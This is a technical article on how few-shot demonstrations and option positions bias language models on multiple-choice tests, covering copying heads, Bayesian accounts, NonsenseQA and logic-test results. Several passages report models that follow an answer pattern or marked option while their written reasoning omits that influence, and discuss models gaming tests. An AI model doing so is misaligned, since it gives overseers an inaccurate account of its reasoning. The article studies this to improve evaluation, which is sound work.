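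Other things being equal, the readers in Qwen3-4B give the last label about 1.6 to 2.3 times the weight of the first. However, another 24 heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, lower the probability of the most recent label. Without these heads, the model favoured whichever label came last. Reordering twelve demonstrations in the intact model left the average result unchanged, although it still changed the odds by a factor of more than 2.7 on half of the prompts. Giving more attention to late answers therefore doesn't necessarily bias the model's predictions towards them.

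The link between frequency and attention is also less simple than in the example with equal scores. In prompts of a fixed length, a label that appeared more often received more attention in total. But when Gao and Gao lengthened the prompt, the total mostly stayed the same and was split among more copies. One head gave 18% of its attention to six matching labels and 19% to nine. The last feedforward layers, which process each token's vector separately, also favoured the most frequent label, so some majority label bias may arise outside the attention heads.

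Repetition also affects whether the readers copy a label at all. When every label in a prompt was different, Qwen3-4B's readers put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt, and the model gave one of the labels only 10% of the time. Llama-3.2-3B still gave one of the labels 67% of the time. If option letters work the same way, Qwen3-4B should copy more after the answers B, B than after B, C, but Gao and Gao did not test this.

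Researchers found the same components in Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, and the attention heads identified in the base 4B model performed the same function in its instruction-tuned version. The evidence therefore covers recent models, but only small ones. Outside researchers cannot repeat these experiments on the largest commercial models because they cannot access the models' internals.

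These tasks also differ from a logic test because "Foo" always stands for the same class of sentence, which makes it useful to copy the label of a similar demonstration. Option letters on a logic test have no fixed meaning, so if B was correct for one syllogism, that is no reason to choose B for the next. A head that matches similar questions might copy the letter anyway.

### Demonstrations as evidence

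Suppose that the text of a question supports A and B equally and rules out the other options, while the demonstrations suggest that A is correct three times as often as B. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence from the question:

```
odds of A against B = prior odds × evidence from the question
                    = 3/1 × 1/1
                    = 3/1, so P(A) = 75%
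```

Choosing A is then reasonable. But if the question itself favours B by 9 to 1, the odds of A become 3 × 1/9 = 1/3, so B is the better choice, with a probability of 75%. If the demonstrations are used correctly, they decide the answer only when the question favours B by less than 3 to 1.

How many demonstrations justify a prior of 3 to 1 depends on what the reasoner expected beforehand. With two possible answers, the general form of the earlier calculation for film reviews is

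P(A) = (a + n_A) / (a + b + n_A + n_B)

where n_A and n_B count the demonstrations with each answer, and a and b act as imaginary earlier observations. If a = b = 1, two demonstrations with the answer A are enough, since (1 + 2) / (2 + 2) = 75%. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) applies this model to in-context labels and describes a case in which three flipped examples nearly reverse the initial probabilities. But someone who knows that test designers spread correct answers evenly should start with much larger values. With a = b = 50, the same two demonstrations raise the probability of A only to 51%. On a lettered test, then, a short run of identical answers justifies very little bias.

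Language models do follow this kind of counting to some extent. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) gave open models a series of coin flips and measured the probability they assigned to heads on the next flip. The models initially favoured heads, but their predictions moved towards the observed frequencies. The size of this shift is less reliable. In a similar *BayesBench* (2026) test, small models often stayed too close to 50%, while larger ones frequently became far more confident than the flips justified.

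Gupta and colleagues also found almost no correlation between the amount of attention to a group of flips and the accuracy of the model's estimate. This is a problem for any theory in which more attention means better use of the evidence, but less so for copying, which predicts the direction of the model's answer and not its accuracy.

### Why counting does not explain recency

The formula uses only how often each answer occurs, so the sequences A, A, A, B and B, A, A, A should have the same effect. To fit the models' behaviour, Gupta and colleagues added a discount factor γ. Before counting each new observation, they multiplied both existing totals by γ, so older observations gradually lost influence. A value of 1 means no discount.

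The table applies their fitted values to the answers A, A, A, B, starting from a = b = 1. The percentages are calculations from the formula, not measurements on a test.

| Model | Fitted γ | Predicted probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| No discount | 1.00 | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.69 | 58% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.47 | 44% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.33 | 32% |

In the last two rows, a single B at the end outweighs three earlier As, much as one negative review outweighed three positive ones in GPT-3. Discounting earlier flips made sense in the experiment because the coin's bias changed halfway through. Demonstrations in random order have no such trend, so although discounting describes recency bias, it doesn't justify giving later demonstrations more weight.

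A discount also cannot explain why a model would move away from the most recent answer. Tan, Hou and colleagues (2025) found this tendency in Qwen2.5 models when there were few demonstrations, and it faded as they added more. Their paper, *Surprise Calibration for Better In-Context Learning*, also treats demonstrations as successive updates to a prior. Heads like the brakes in Qwen3 could produce this tendency, although Gao and Gao did not examine Qwen2.5.

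### When copying overrides a correct answer

Copying can also replace an answer the model seems to have found. *Overthinking the Truth* (2023) describes "false induction heads" in later layers, which attend to wrong labels in similar demonstrations and make those labels more likely. Removing these heads reduced the copying of wrong labels, while removing random heads barely helped. According to *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), at least two other groups of heads are involved in handling false demonstrations.

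Liu examined the internal vectors of two small models after eight demonstrations labelled "cat". In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, vectors from layers 9 to 11 favoured the correct answer, "dog", on nearly every test item, but by layer 14 the share of items had fallen to zero. After balanced demonstrations, it fell only to 49%. All the items scored had the answer "dog", so the middle-layer result could reflect a general lean towards "dog" rather than recognition of the right answer.

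The experiments on Pythia-1B give stronger evidence that attention causes the errors. Liu replaced the attention outputs in three layers with those from a prompt with balanced labels. The average probability of "dog" rose from 5% to 43%, close to the balanced prompt's 44%. Replacing the outputs of four of the model's 128 heads closed 88% of the gap. However, switching off the heads that most favoured "cat" did not restore the correct answer, which suggests that other heads can have the same effect.

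Liu argues that no Bayesian calculation would find the correct answer and then discard it. That argument isn't decisive, because a model could assess the test item in its middle layers and apply the prior later. The sudden collapse in Qwen3-8B when the eighth label also became "cat" doesn't rule out a Bayesian explanation either. Liu accepts that identical labels are strong evidence for a task with a constant answer. A reasoner who expects nearly all answers to be the same (a = b = 0.1) would give "cat" odds of 6.5 to 1 after seven "cat" labels out of eight, and 81 to 1 after eight.

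The effect of the exception's position is harder to explain this way. Liu's single "dog" label restored accuracy only when it came last, although the label counts were the same in every position. On a logic test, the premises are also much stronger evidence than the letters of earlier answers. If a model can derive the answer but still gives the demonstrations' most common letter, it is probably copying or updating much more than the evidence supports.

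## When the correct answer sits in the same place in the examples and in the test

When a model answers an ordinary question with the same letter as the demonstrations, it may have copied the letter or reasoned its way to it. Nowak and colleagues removed this ambiguity with NonsenseQA, a set of 1,000 questions made of random words, each with four options that are also random words. One option, picked at random, counts as correct, and the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters. The questions contain no clues to their answers, so a model should score about 25%.

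The experiment then changes where the correct options stand. In one run, Nowak and colleagues moved the correct option to A in all five demonstrations and in every test question. They did the same for B, C and D in further runs. Other researchers had already moved test answers to a single letter to measure letter priors, but here the answers in the demonstrations moved too. An invented prompt in this style, with four of the five demonstrations left out, looks like this:

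```
Velvet ladder seventeen borrow quietly?
A. Harvest
B. Slope
C. Thimble
D. Ninety
Answer: A

[four more demonstrations, all with the answer A]

Orbit mustard gently the window forty?
A. Pencil
B. River
C. Copper
D. Elbow
Answer:
```

The correct answer to the test question is A, as it was in the examples, and it can be worked out only from the answers to those examples. The experiment tested thirteen open models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, all instructed to think step by step before giving a letter. Across the four positions of the correct answer, no model's average accuracy was below 40%, and two models averaged above 95%. The table shows results for seven of the models.

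| Model | Average | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.4% | 92.4% | 97.3% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 95.2% | 92.9% | 99.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.1% | 72.8% | 91.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.7% | 43.3% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 54.1% | 32.0% | 81.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.4% | 33.4% | 62.4% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 40.3% | 30.1% | 49.5% |

A model that ignores the demonstrations averages 25% over the four placements, whichever letters it prefers, so anything above 25% in these averages must come from the demonstrations. If a model follows their pattern on a share r of the questions and guesses evenly on the others, its average is r + (1 − r)/4. By this formula, GPT-OSS-20B followed the pattern on about 94% of the questions and Ministral-3-8B on about 20%. A preference for some letters or places probably strengthened or weakened the pattern's effect in individual runs, since Qwen3-30B-A3B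 scored 81.6% with one letter and 32.0% with another.

With the correct answers in their original random order, Nowak and colleagues report that all the models scored around 25%. This confirms that the key was random, but it says nothing about bias, since a model that answers A every time would also score 25%. (Their detailed results list much higher figures as "original", up to 99.4%. No model could score that against a random key, so the column must hold one of the fixed-letter runs.)

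### Models that cite the pattern and models that follow it silently

Nowak and colleagues sort the models into three types by how they behave on NonsenseQA. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, is their example of explicit bias, because it refers to the demonstration answers when it reasons about the new question. Qwen3-8B follows the pattern without referring to it, which they call implicit bias. Google's Gemma-3-27B is their example of the third type, which follows the pattern only slightly and unreliably.

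Bias that goes unmentioned in a model's reasoning is the most troublesome kind for someone who reads that reasoning to check a test, and it is common when the correct answer is always in the same position. In *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025) used demonstrations whose correct answer was always the first option. When this pattern changed a model's answer, the written reasoning rarely mentioned it, even in reasoning models. It more often mentioned an asterisk placed beside the correct option. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest that a model can present a mark as a reasonable thing to rely on, while an option's position looks irrelevant to the question.

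A model may also behave differently on real questions. GPT-OSS-20B has little to write about on NonsenseQA except the earlier answers, so results there don't show whether it would cite them while working through a syllogism.

### What a score on nonsense can show

In a summary for general readers, Nowak and colleagues ask what would stop models that can game a nonsense test from gaming real ones. One possible answer is that real questions have content, which gives models evidence besides the answer pattern. On NonsenseQA the pattern is the only evidence, so following it is the best strategy, and a person who noticed the run of As would probably do the same.

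The high scores do not show that the pull of the pattern is strong, either. Take the counting model from the previous section, extended to four letters, and a reasoner who firmly expects an even key (50 imaginary earlier observations for each letter). After five demonstrations with the answer A, the probabilities are

```
P(A)                = (50 + 5) / (200 + 5) = 26.8%
P(B) = P(C) = P(D)  =  50      / (200 + 5) = 24.4%
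```

This preference is very slight, but a reasoner who always picks the most probable option would still answer A every time and score 100% when the correct answers are at A. On a real question, evidence favouring B over A by slightly more than 1.1 to 1 would change the answer to B. A score of 95% on NonsenseQA could therefore reflect either a very weak influence or a very strong one.

NonsenseQA clearly shows that the answer pattern influences the model's choice when nothing else favors one option, but it can't show the pattern overriding a correct answer, because its questions have none.

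Using real questions does not fix this if the pattern points to the correct answer. When the correct answer was at A, the invented model from the first section scored 88% whether or not the pattern also overrode some of its knowledge, because an override towards A cannot lower the score when A is correct.

### The same pattern on real questions

Nowak and colleagues also ran the experiment on CommonsenseQA, a five-option test of everyday knowledge, where their results allow a cleaner comparison. They ran two versions, and in both they moved the correct test answers to each letter in turn. In one version they also moved the demonstration answers to the same letter, and in the other they left the demonstrations unchanged. The test questions were identical, so the difference between the versions comes from the demonstrations.

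The averages below cover the five placements and are calculated from the published results for each model.

| Model | NonsenseQA, demonstrations moved | CommonsenseQA, demonstrations unchanged | CommonsenseQA, demonstrations moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 72.8% | 44.7% | 68.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 89.1% | 74.1% | 88.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 95.4% | 73.9% | 84.4% |
| Nemotron-Cascade-8B | 95.2% | 83.8% | 86.7% |
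| Qwen3-8B | 66.7% | 82.4% | 85.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.4% | 81.2% | 82.9% |

All thirteen models did better when the demonstrations pointed to the correct letter, with gains of about 1 to 24 points and a median of about 3. So models use the pattern on real questions, at least on this test. The gain for Nemotron-3-Nano is less certain than the others because its accuracy in the original order, which was the same in both versions, was 63.9% in one set of runs and 74.0% in the other. The other twelve models differed by no more than about two points between the two sets.

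How often a model followed the pattern on NonsenseQA poorly predicted how much the pattern raised its score on CommonsenseQA. GPT-OSS-20B gained about 10 points and Nemotron-Cascade-8B about 3, although they had followed the pattern equally often on NonsenseQA. The models that gained most were among those that had made the most mistakes without the pattern. This is consistent with models using the pattern to break ties, since those that made more mistakes were probably undecided on more questions.

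It isn't proof, though, because a wrong answer that turns into a right one may have been either a guess or a firm mistake that the pattern overrode. These runs also can't show whether a model would give up a correct answer as readily as a wrong one.

### Matched and mismatched conditions

The missing comparison requires a mismatched condition, in which the answer pattern in the demonstrations points to a wrong test answer. For example, all five demonstrations might have the answer A while the correct test answer is B, C or D. In their main experiments, Nowak and colleagues compare matched runs, in which the pattern points to the correct answer, with runs in the original order. They include no fully mismatched condition.

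On NonsenseQA, a mismatched condition would add no information, because its average accuracy can be calculated from the matched accuracy. When the correct answer is always A in the examples, any answer the model gives is correct under exactly one of the four possible placements of the correct answer in the test, so the four accuracies add up to 100%. GPT-OSS-20B scored 95.4% in the matched condition, so it would have to average (100 − 95.4)/3, or about 1.5%, in the mismatched one.

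On real questions the two conditions carry different information. These are the figures for the invented model again, with the demonstrations at A:

| | Tie-breaking only | Tie-breaking and overriding |
|---|---|---|
| Matched (correct answer at A) | 88% | 88% |
| Mismatched (correct answer at B, C or D) | 64% | 52% |
| Mismatched, only questions the model knew | 100% | 80% |

The middle row alone can't separate tie-breaking from overriding, because tie-breaking by itself lowers the score from 70% with even guessing to 64%, without affecting the answers the model knows. The bottom row does separate them. A tester first uses demonstrations without a pattern to find the questions the model answers correctly regardless of where the correct option appears, then asks those questions again with mismatched demonstrations. Correct answers that now change to A may have been overridden. Some would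 have changed anyway, because models don't always answer the same question the same way, so the tester also needs to know how often answers change when nothing relevant has changed.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, measured a different cue in roughly this way. Their examples were easy questions with a black square beside the correct option. In the test question, taken from MMLU, the square was beside an option that might be wrong. They compared each answer with the one the model gave without the cue, and counted how often it switched to the marked option. Across the cues they tried, reasoning models switched on roughly 10% to 30% of the questions, although some models resisted particular cues. Small changes to the prompt and random variation produced switches on only about 1% to 5%.

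The models answered most of these questions correctly without a cue, so when they switched, they usually replaced a right answer with a wrong one. This is closer to a cue overriding what a model knows than any result on NonsenseQA. However, some of the right answers may have been lucky choices between two close options, and Chua and Evans did not separate those from answers the models firmly knew. A square printed in the test question is also a much more obvious cue than a run of letters in the demonstrations, yet the models often didn't acknowledge it. DeepSeek-R1 described the square's influence in 25% of the cases where it had switched, and the best of the ordinary models did so in 3%.

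Balasubramanian and colleagues tested something closer to this pattern. For the language models, they used two-option questions from five BIG-Bench Hard tasks, including "web of lies", which asks whether someone in a chain of truth-tellers and liars is telling the truth. The correct answer came first in every demonstration. Each test question appeared in two versions, one with the correct option first (matched) and one with it second (mismatched). Accuracy differed moderately between the versions, and by less than it did for cues in the content of the questions.

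To check whether such a difference is more than chance, they used McNemar's test, which looks only at the questions where the two versions had different outcomes:

χ² = (a − b)² / (a + b)

Here a is the number of questions the model got right only in the matched version, and b the number it got right only in the mismatched one. If a were 30 and b were 12, χ² would be 7.7, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. The test shows that the position of the correct option matters, but it doesn't show why, because a model that tends to choose the first option would also do better when the correct option is first, with or without a pattern in the demonstrations.

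In a parallel experiment with images, Balasubramanian and colleagues found large gaps even when the examples had no pattern or the prompt contained no examples. Across the cues in that experiment, biased examples significantly widened the gaps only in reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards correct answers. A mismatched condition therefore needs a control with patternless examples to show whether the examples caused the difference.

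Moving only the test answers doesn't produce a clean mismatched condition. Li and colleagues did this on MMLU with the same five demonstrations in every run, so how closely each run's test answers matched the demonstrations depended on the answer letters in those five.

### Dashes instead of letters

Nowak and colleagues propose a different way of asking and scoring the questions, which they call Matched-and-Dashed. ("Matched" refers here to matching the text of an answer, not to the matched condition above.) It has three steps:

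1. Put the same dash in front of every option, in the demonstrations and in the test question, instead of A, B, C and D.
2. Ask the model to reason and then repeat the chosen option word for word, without a letter.
3. Extract the final answer from the output, and pick the option whose meaning is closest to it.

For the last step, a small language model turns the answer and each option into a vector. The similarity between two vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

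similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The value is 1 for identical texts. Unlike cloze scoring, this method shows the model all the options and lets it reason, and it works without access to the model's probabilities. It also adds little time. Testing a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model on CommonsenseQA took 37.4 seconds instead of 36.3.

The protocol changes both the labels and the form of the answer, so Nowak and colleagues tested all four combinations on NonsenseQA, moving the demonstrations as before.

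| Option labels | Model answers with | Result on NonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | a letter | No model near 25% on average |
| Dashes | a letter | Lower, with some runs near 25%, but Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B still high |
| Letters | the full text | Six of thirteen models near 25% on average |
| Dashes | the full text | Eight of thirteen models near 25% on average |

Changing the form of the answer had a larger effect than changing the labels. This fits the copying mechanism, because demonstrations that end in "Harvest" and "Slope" have no repeated answer to copy. When dashes replace the labels but the answers remain letters, the demonstrations still end in A, A, A, and the model presumably works out which letter belongs to which place in the list.

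Some models stayed well above chance even with both changes. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 54.0%, Nemotron-Cascade-8B 49.0% and Llama-3.1-8B 38.4%. GPT-OSS-20B and Llama did not come near 25% under any placement. "Near 25%" also fits some of the eight models only loosely. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 51.1% under one placement and averaged about 27% over the other three.

The likely reason is the order of the options, which dashes leave unchanged. If the correct option comes first in all five demonstrations, a model can learn to choose the first one. Nowak and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't correct for position bias, and suggest that this bias may keep some models above 25%.

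### What the fall in variance measures

On real tests, there is no known chance level to return to, so Nowak and colleagues used the variance of accuracy across runs as their main measure. Each model had one run in the original order and one for each letter. They then divided the two variances:

variance ratio = variance with dashes and full text / variance with letters

A ratio below 1 means the new protocol made accuracy more stable. The geometric mean over thirteen models and five tests was 0.33, a threefold reduction. This corresponds to a fall of about 43% in the standard deviation, which is easier to interpret because it is in percentage points.

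| Test | Subject | Demonstration answers moved too | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | everyday knowledge | yes | 0.11 |
| INCLUDE (four languages) | academic and professional exams | yes | 0.23 |
| ARC | school science | yes | 0.33 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | no | 0.49 |
| MMLU-Pro | academic subjects, ten options | yes | 0.99 |

The meaning of the last column depends on the third. Where the demonstrations moved too, the fixed-letter runs were all matched and the original run was not. A model that used the pattern therefore scored higher in every fixed-letter run than in the original run, and this gap counted as variance. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B scored 42.9% on CommonsenseQA in the original order and averaged 68.4% over the matched runs. This gap accounts for about 96% of its variance with letters. The new protocol removed most of that variance by stopping the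 model from using the answer pattern in the demonstrations, which is useful but isn't the same as making the model less sensitive to option order in a normal test.

On CommonsenseQA, the variance ratio is about 0.33 with unchanged demonstrations, compared with 0.11 when the demonstrations moved, both calculated in the same way from the results for each model. GPQA, the other test with unchanged demonstrations, has a ratio of 0.49. In an ordinary test, where nobody has lined up the demonstrations with the answers, it is therefore more realistic to expect a two- to threefold reduction in variance than a ninefold one.

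Low variance can also be misleading. On NonsenseQA with letters, GPT-OSS-20B had a variance of only 3.4 because it followed the pattern almost perfectly in every answer position. With dashes and full text, its accuracy fell by more than 40 points towards chance, while the variance rose to 27.8.

Measures of consistency have the same weakness. Nowak and colleagues discuss one called SCORE, which is the share of pairs of runs in which a model gives the same answer. A model could get every four-option question wrong in the original order, then follow the pattern to the correct option in all four matched runs. Six of the ten pairs of runs would agree, so the model would have a consistency of 0.6 without solving any of the questions. With ten options, 45 of the 55 pairs would agree, for a consistency of 0.82.

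### Where the protocol did not help

On MMLU-Pro, the average ratio was 0.99. Variance fell in seven of the thirteen models and rose in the others, to almost four times its previous level in GPT-OSS-20B. The results with letters were already unexpected, because eleven of the thirteen models scored 2 to 19 points lower in the matched runs than in the original order. Matched demonstrations should have raised the scores, as they did on CommonsenseQA. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 58.5% in the original order and averaged about 42% in the matched runs.

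Nowak and colleagues point to the ten options and to signs that the models may have seen the test in its original order during training. If a model remembers a question with its options in a certain order, moving the correct option makes the question less familiar. Using dashes or full-text answers would not fix that. Whatever the cause, its effect on this test outweighed any help from five demonstrations with the correct letter.

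The protocol can also lower accuracy. On CommonsenseQA with unchanged demonstrations, the average over all thirteen models barely changed, from 73.9% with letters to 74.3% with dashes and full text. On MMLU-Pro, the average fell from 49.7% to 46.0%. GPT-OSS-20B dropped from 45.6% to 36.7% on GPQA, where the demonstrations were also unchanged, so the loss of a matched pattern can't explain the drop. Repeating a long technical option may be harder for the model than naming a letter, or the extraction step may miss some of its answers. On MMLU-Pro, the main extraction rule worked on over 95% of the outputs of ten models, but on only 73% and 84% for the two DeepSeek models. For the remaining outputs, the software used looser rules, such as taking the last sentence.

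None of the five tests consists of deductive logic questions. The last step could be harder on logic tests because the options often differ by a single word, such as "Nadia is a clerk" and "Nadia is not a clerk", or by the order of two names, and the sentence vectors for such pairs can be very similar. If the model repeats its option exactly, the match is still perfect, but a loose paraphrase could be matched to the wrong option. For logic questions, it would be safer to look for an exact copy of an option first and use similarity only when there is none.

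A more radical approach is to drop the options. *New paper it is time to move on from MCQs for LLM*, a post on the forum LessWrong, recommends letting the model answer freely and having a second language model compare its answer with a reference answer. Without options, the correct answers can't form a pattern of letters or positions. But many logic questions need options. "Which of the following must be true?" has countless correct answers without a list, and a tester who keeps the list still has to decide where to put the correct option.

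## What has been measured on logic tests

There is less evidence from logic questions than from knowledge tests, and little of it concerns the answer letters in the demonstrations. Several researchers changed the position of the correct option in the test questions, and one of them also varied the number and order of the demonstrations. The only experiments that deliberately changed the demonstrations' answer letters set them all to (A), and their results conflict.

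### LSAT logic games with one to five demonstrations

Malik tested five models from 2023 and early 2024 on 413 logic-game questions from 18 LSAT exams. Each question has five options, and Malik asked it five times, rotating the options so that the correct answer appeared once under each letter. A model that always chose the same letter would therefore score 20%. GPT-4 scored highest, at 33.0%, with written reasoning and no demonstrations. GPT-3.5 reached 23.2%. GPT-4 did no better when the correct option was in its original position (32.2%), so there was no sign that it had memorized the answer letters from its training text.

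For the few-shot trials, Malik used 43 "in-and-out" questions, in which every person or object goes into one of two groups, such as cookbooks published in the fall or in the spring. He used five other questions of this type as demonstrations, each with a worked solution that ended in the correct letter. He tested GPT-3.5 on the 43 questions, in all five rotations, in 32 trials with one to five demonstrations. The experiment varied both the test options and the demonstrations, but never the demonstration letters alone.

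In some settings, GPT-3.5 was right 30% of the time when the correct answer was E and 17% of the time when it was A. The gap varied with the number of demonstrations. Because the model scored barely above chance overall, it should have chosen E about 30% of the time and A about 17%. This bias is mild compared with GPT-3's on the film-review prompt, where it answered Negative almost 90% of the time.

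The lean is also uncertain. With five trials per setting, a 13-point gap would be about 3.2 standard errors if all the answers were independent. But the trials repeated the same 43 questions, and if only 43 answers per letter count as independent, the gap is 1.4 standard errors. The correct figure is somewhere between the two, and 13 points was among the largest gaps in several settings.

Even if the lean is real, its link to the number of demonstrations doesn't show that their answer letters caused it. Each extra demonstration also lengthened the prompt by a full worked solution, which could strengthen or weaken any preference the model already had for certain letters. The solutions also contain many letters besides the correct one. The solution to the cookbook question goes through the options from A to E, rejects four of them by letter, and then gives the answer C. In such a solution,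 E is the last option the model reads about before the answer, whether or not E is correct. A tendency to repeat recent letters could therefore favour E even if the answer key had no pattern.

The one-shot trials could have tested this more directly. In one of them, the only demonstration was the cookbook question, whose answer is C. If that letter mattered, GPT-3.5 should have been more accurate on questions with answer C in that trial than in trials where the demonstration had a different answer. Malik averaged the accuracy for each letter over all trials with the same number of demonstrations, which hides any such difference.

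The five-shot trials rule out one explanation. Malik used the same five demonstrations in five orders, moving the first demonstration to the end to make each new order. In the table, demonstration 1 is the cookbook question.

| Order of the demonstrations | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 28.4% | 27.9% |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | 13.5% | 17.2% |
| 3, 4, 5, 1, 2 | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| 4, 5, 1, 2, 3 | 16.7% | 20.0% |
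| 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 18.6% | not repeated |

Each letter was equally common in all five orders, so majority label bias cannot explain the differences. Recency bias is also a poor explanation. If the correct answers are spread evenly across the letters, a bias that only breaks ties would not change the score, and one that completely overrides the model's own choice would lower it only to 20%. The second order scored below 20% in both runs, though chance could account for part of that. Malik noticed that after five demonstrations GPT-3.5 sometimes misunderstood what to do with the sixth question, and an answer without a usable letter is always wrong.

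The best order began with the cookbook question and the worst ended with it. The best prompts with three and four demonstrations also began with this question, which was the most helpful single demonstration. Malik suggests that models use information at the start of a prompt better than information in the middle. Repeated runs differed by up to 3.7 points even though Malik turned off random sampling, so smaller differences between orders mean little.

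All four few-shot prompts lowered GPT-4's score on the same 43 questions, from 47% without demonstrations to 38% or less. An overriding effect would lower accuracy on a balanced answer key, but Malik offers another possible explanation, that a worked solution ties the model to one method when the next puzzle needs a different one. GPT-3.5's results partly fit this explanation. Good demonstrations raised its accuracy on the easiest questions from 23.6% to as much as 36.3%, but some of the same prompts lowered its accuracy on the hardest.

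### Demonstrations whose answer is always (A)

The best-known experiment on answer letters in few-shot examples is by Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023). Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) report in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* that, in this experiment, a few-shot prompt whose answers were always (A) led models to write reasoning that justified (A) on a new question. Young (2026) writes in *Lie to Me* that the experiment used BIG-Bench Hard and that the models' reasoning never mentioned the features that had influenced them. Neither account gives the size of the shift or separate results for the logic tasks in BIG-Bench Hard.

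Chua and colleagues tried the same pattern on GPT-3.5, having it write out its reasoning. Their tests always favoured a wrong option, as in the mismatched condition described earlier, and measured how much more often the model chose that option than with a neutral prompt. The run of (A) answers had too little effect to be useful, so they left it out of their main tests. Other misleading examples strongly biased the same model on questions that included LogiQA.

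The two results are compatible, because an effect can be real in one model and weak in another. GPT-3.5's existing biases may also have contributed. In Malik's few-shot trials, it did worst when the correct answer was at A. If it generally avoids A, a run of As would first have to overcome that bias. A run of Es might have had a larger effect. This is a guess, since Malik used a different version of GPT-3.5 and different questions from Chua and colleagues, but it would be easy to test by repeating the experiment with each letter.

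The two-option experiment by Balasubramanian and colleagues falls between these results. The position of the correct option made a moderate difference, but the demonstrations may not be the only cause.

### Shuffled options in ReClor and LogiQA

Other researchers shuffled the answer options in the test questions instead of studying the demonstrations. This is a weaker test than moving every correct answer to one letter, because correct answers that are spread evenly across the letters stay roughly even after a random shuffle. That balance can still hide a model's tendency to favor certain letters when it guesses.

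In *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models on Out-of-Distribution Logical Reasoning Tasks*, Bao, Gendron and colleagues (2023) shuffled the answer options in the validation questions of ReClor, LogiQA and LogiQA v2.

| Test | Questions | GPT-3.5, original | GPT-3.5, shuffled | GPT-4, original | GPT-4, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReClor | 500 | 57.0% | 57.3% | 87.4% | 84.1% |
| LogiQA | 651 | 37.6% | 39.5% | 43.2% | 52.8% |
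| LogiQA, second version | 1,569 | 50.9% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 26.2% |

The columns differ in the instruction as well as the order of the options. For the shuffled questions, Bao and colleagues gave the models a new instruction, which added an example with shuffled options. Any difference in results between the columns therefore can't be attributed to either change alone.

Bao and colleagues suspect that the models had seen ReClor and LogiQA in training and remembered where the correct answers were. They rule this out for the second version of LogiQA, which appeared after the models' training had ended. If the models had relied on remembered positions, shuffling should have lowered scores on the first two tests but not on the third. The opposite happened. GPT-4 gained 9.6 points on LogiQA, far more than chance would produce with 651 questions.

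A preference for certain letters can't explain the collapse on the third test either, because a model that can work out half of the answers should still get most of them right when the options are reordered. Two smaller models trained on all three datasets collapsed in the same way, Alpaca-7B from 64.1% to 21.6% and Vicuna-7B from 49.1% to 18.2%. All four models had different starting scores and fell to around the guessing rate or below it, so a problem with the prompt or the scoring seems more likely than a shared bias, although Bao and colleagues don't report such a problem.

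The answer format may explain another result. After training on ReClor alone, Alpaca-7B scored 16.8% on the original questions and 52.8% on the shuffled ones. A model that gives a valid letter every time should rarely score so far below 25%. The example in the new instruction may have helped Alpaca produce answers that the software could read, in which case the gain has little to do with option order.

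Three models in the study score each option separately, as in cloze scoring, so the order of the options could not affect their results. One of them, AMR-LE, scored 81.2% on ReClor both before and after the shuffle.

### Scoring each question in four orders

Chung, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *DivLogicEval*, give better evidence of how much individual answers change. They ask each four-option question four times, each time moving the first option to the end of the list. Their strictest measure, Circular, counts a question as correct only if the model gets it right in all four orders.

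GPT-3.5 scored 57.3% on ReClor in the original order but only 32.1% by the Circular measure. On the second version of LogiQA, it scored 51.9% and 15.9%. So of the questions it answered correctly in the original order, it got at least 44% on ReClor and 69% on LogiQA wrong in at least one other order. In Bao and colleagues' experiment, shuffling had barely changed the same model's total on ReClor, even though many of its individual answers evidently changed.

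Some of these changes may be random. If a model were right 90% of the time in any order, and its attempts were independent, it would answer correctly in all four orders only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the time. To separate the effect of order from ordinary variation, a tester would also have to ask each question four times in the same order.

*DivLogicEval* also introduces its own test, whose 12,589 questions require only propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Software makes each question by combining abstract rules, such as "if A then B, so if not B then not A", and then replacing the letters with unrelated everyday sentences so that common sense doesn't help. Chung and colleagues reviewed 900 questions by hand for the test set. Most 2024 models scored below 36% on these, while four graduate students averaged 86.7% on a sample of 60.

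One reason for making DivLogicEval was that ReClor and LogiQA may partly measure abilities other than logical reasoning. When Chung and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to answer without any logical reasoning, its accuracy rose from 57.3% to 59.8% on ReClor and from 51.9% to 53.2% on LogiQA's second version, but fell from 32.2% to 28.6% on DivLogicEval. The differences are small, and the instruction can't really stop the model from reasoning, but the result suggests that a model can answer some ReClor questions by judging which option sounds plausible.

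#### A measure that penalises inconsistency

Circular gives no credit for three correct answers out of four, which makes it harsh and rather unstable from run to run. Chung and colleagues propose a milder version called PartialCircular. For each question, it is

score = (c / 4) × (1 + Σ p(o) × log₄ p(o))

where c is the number of orders in which the model is right, and p(o) is the share of the four answers that went to option o, whatever its letter. The sum is zero when the model always picks the same option and −1 when it picks each option once. (Options the model never picks add nothing.)

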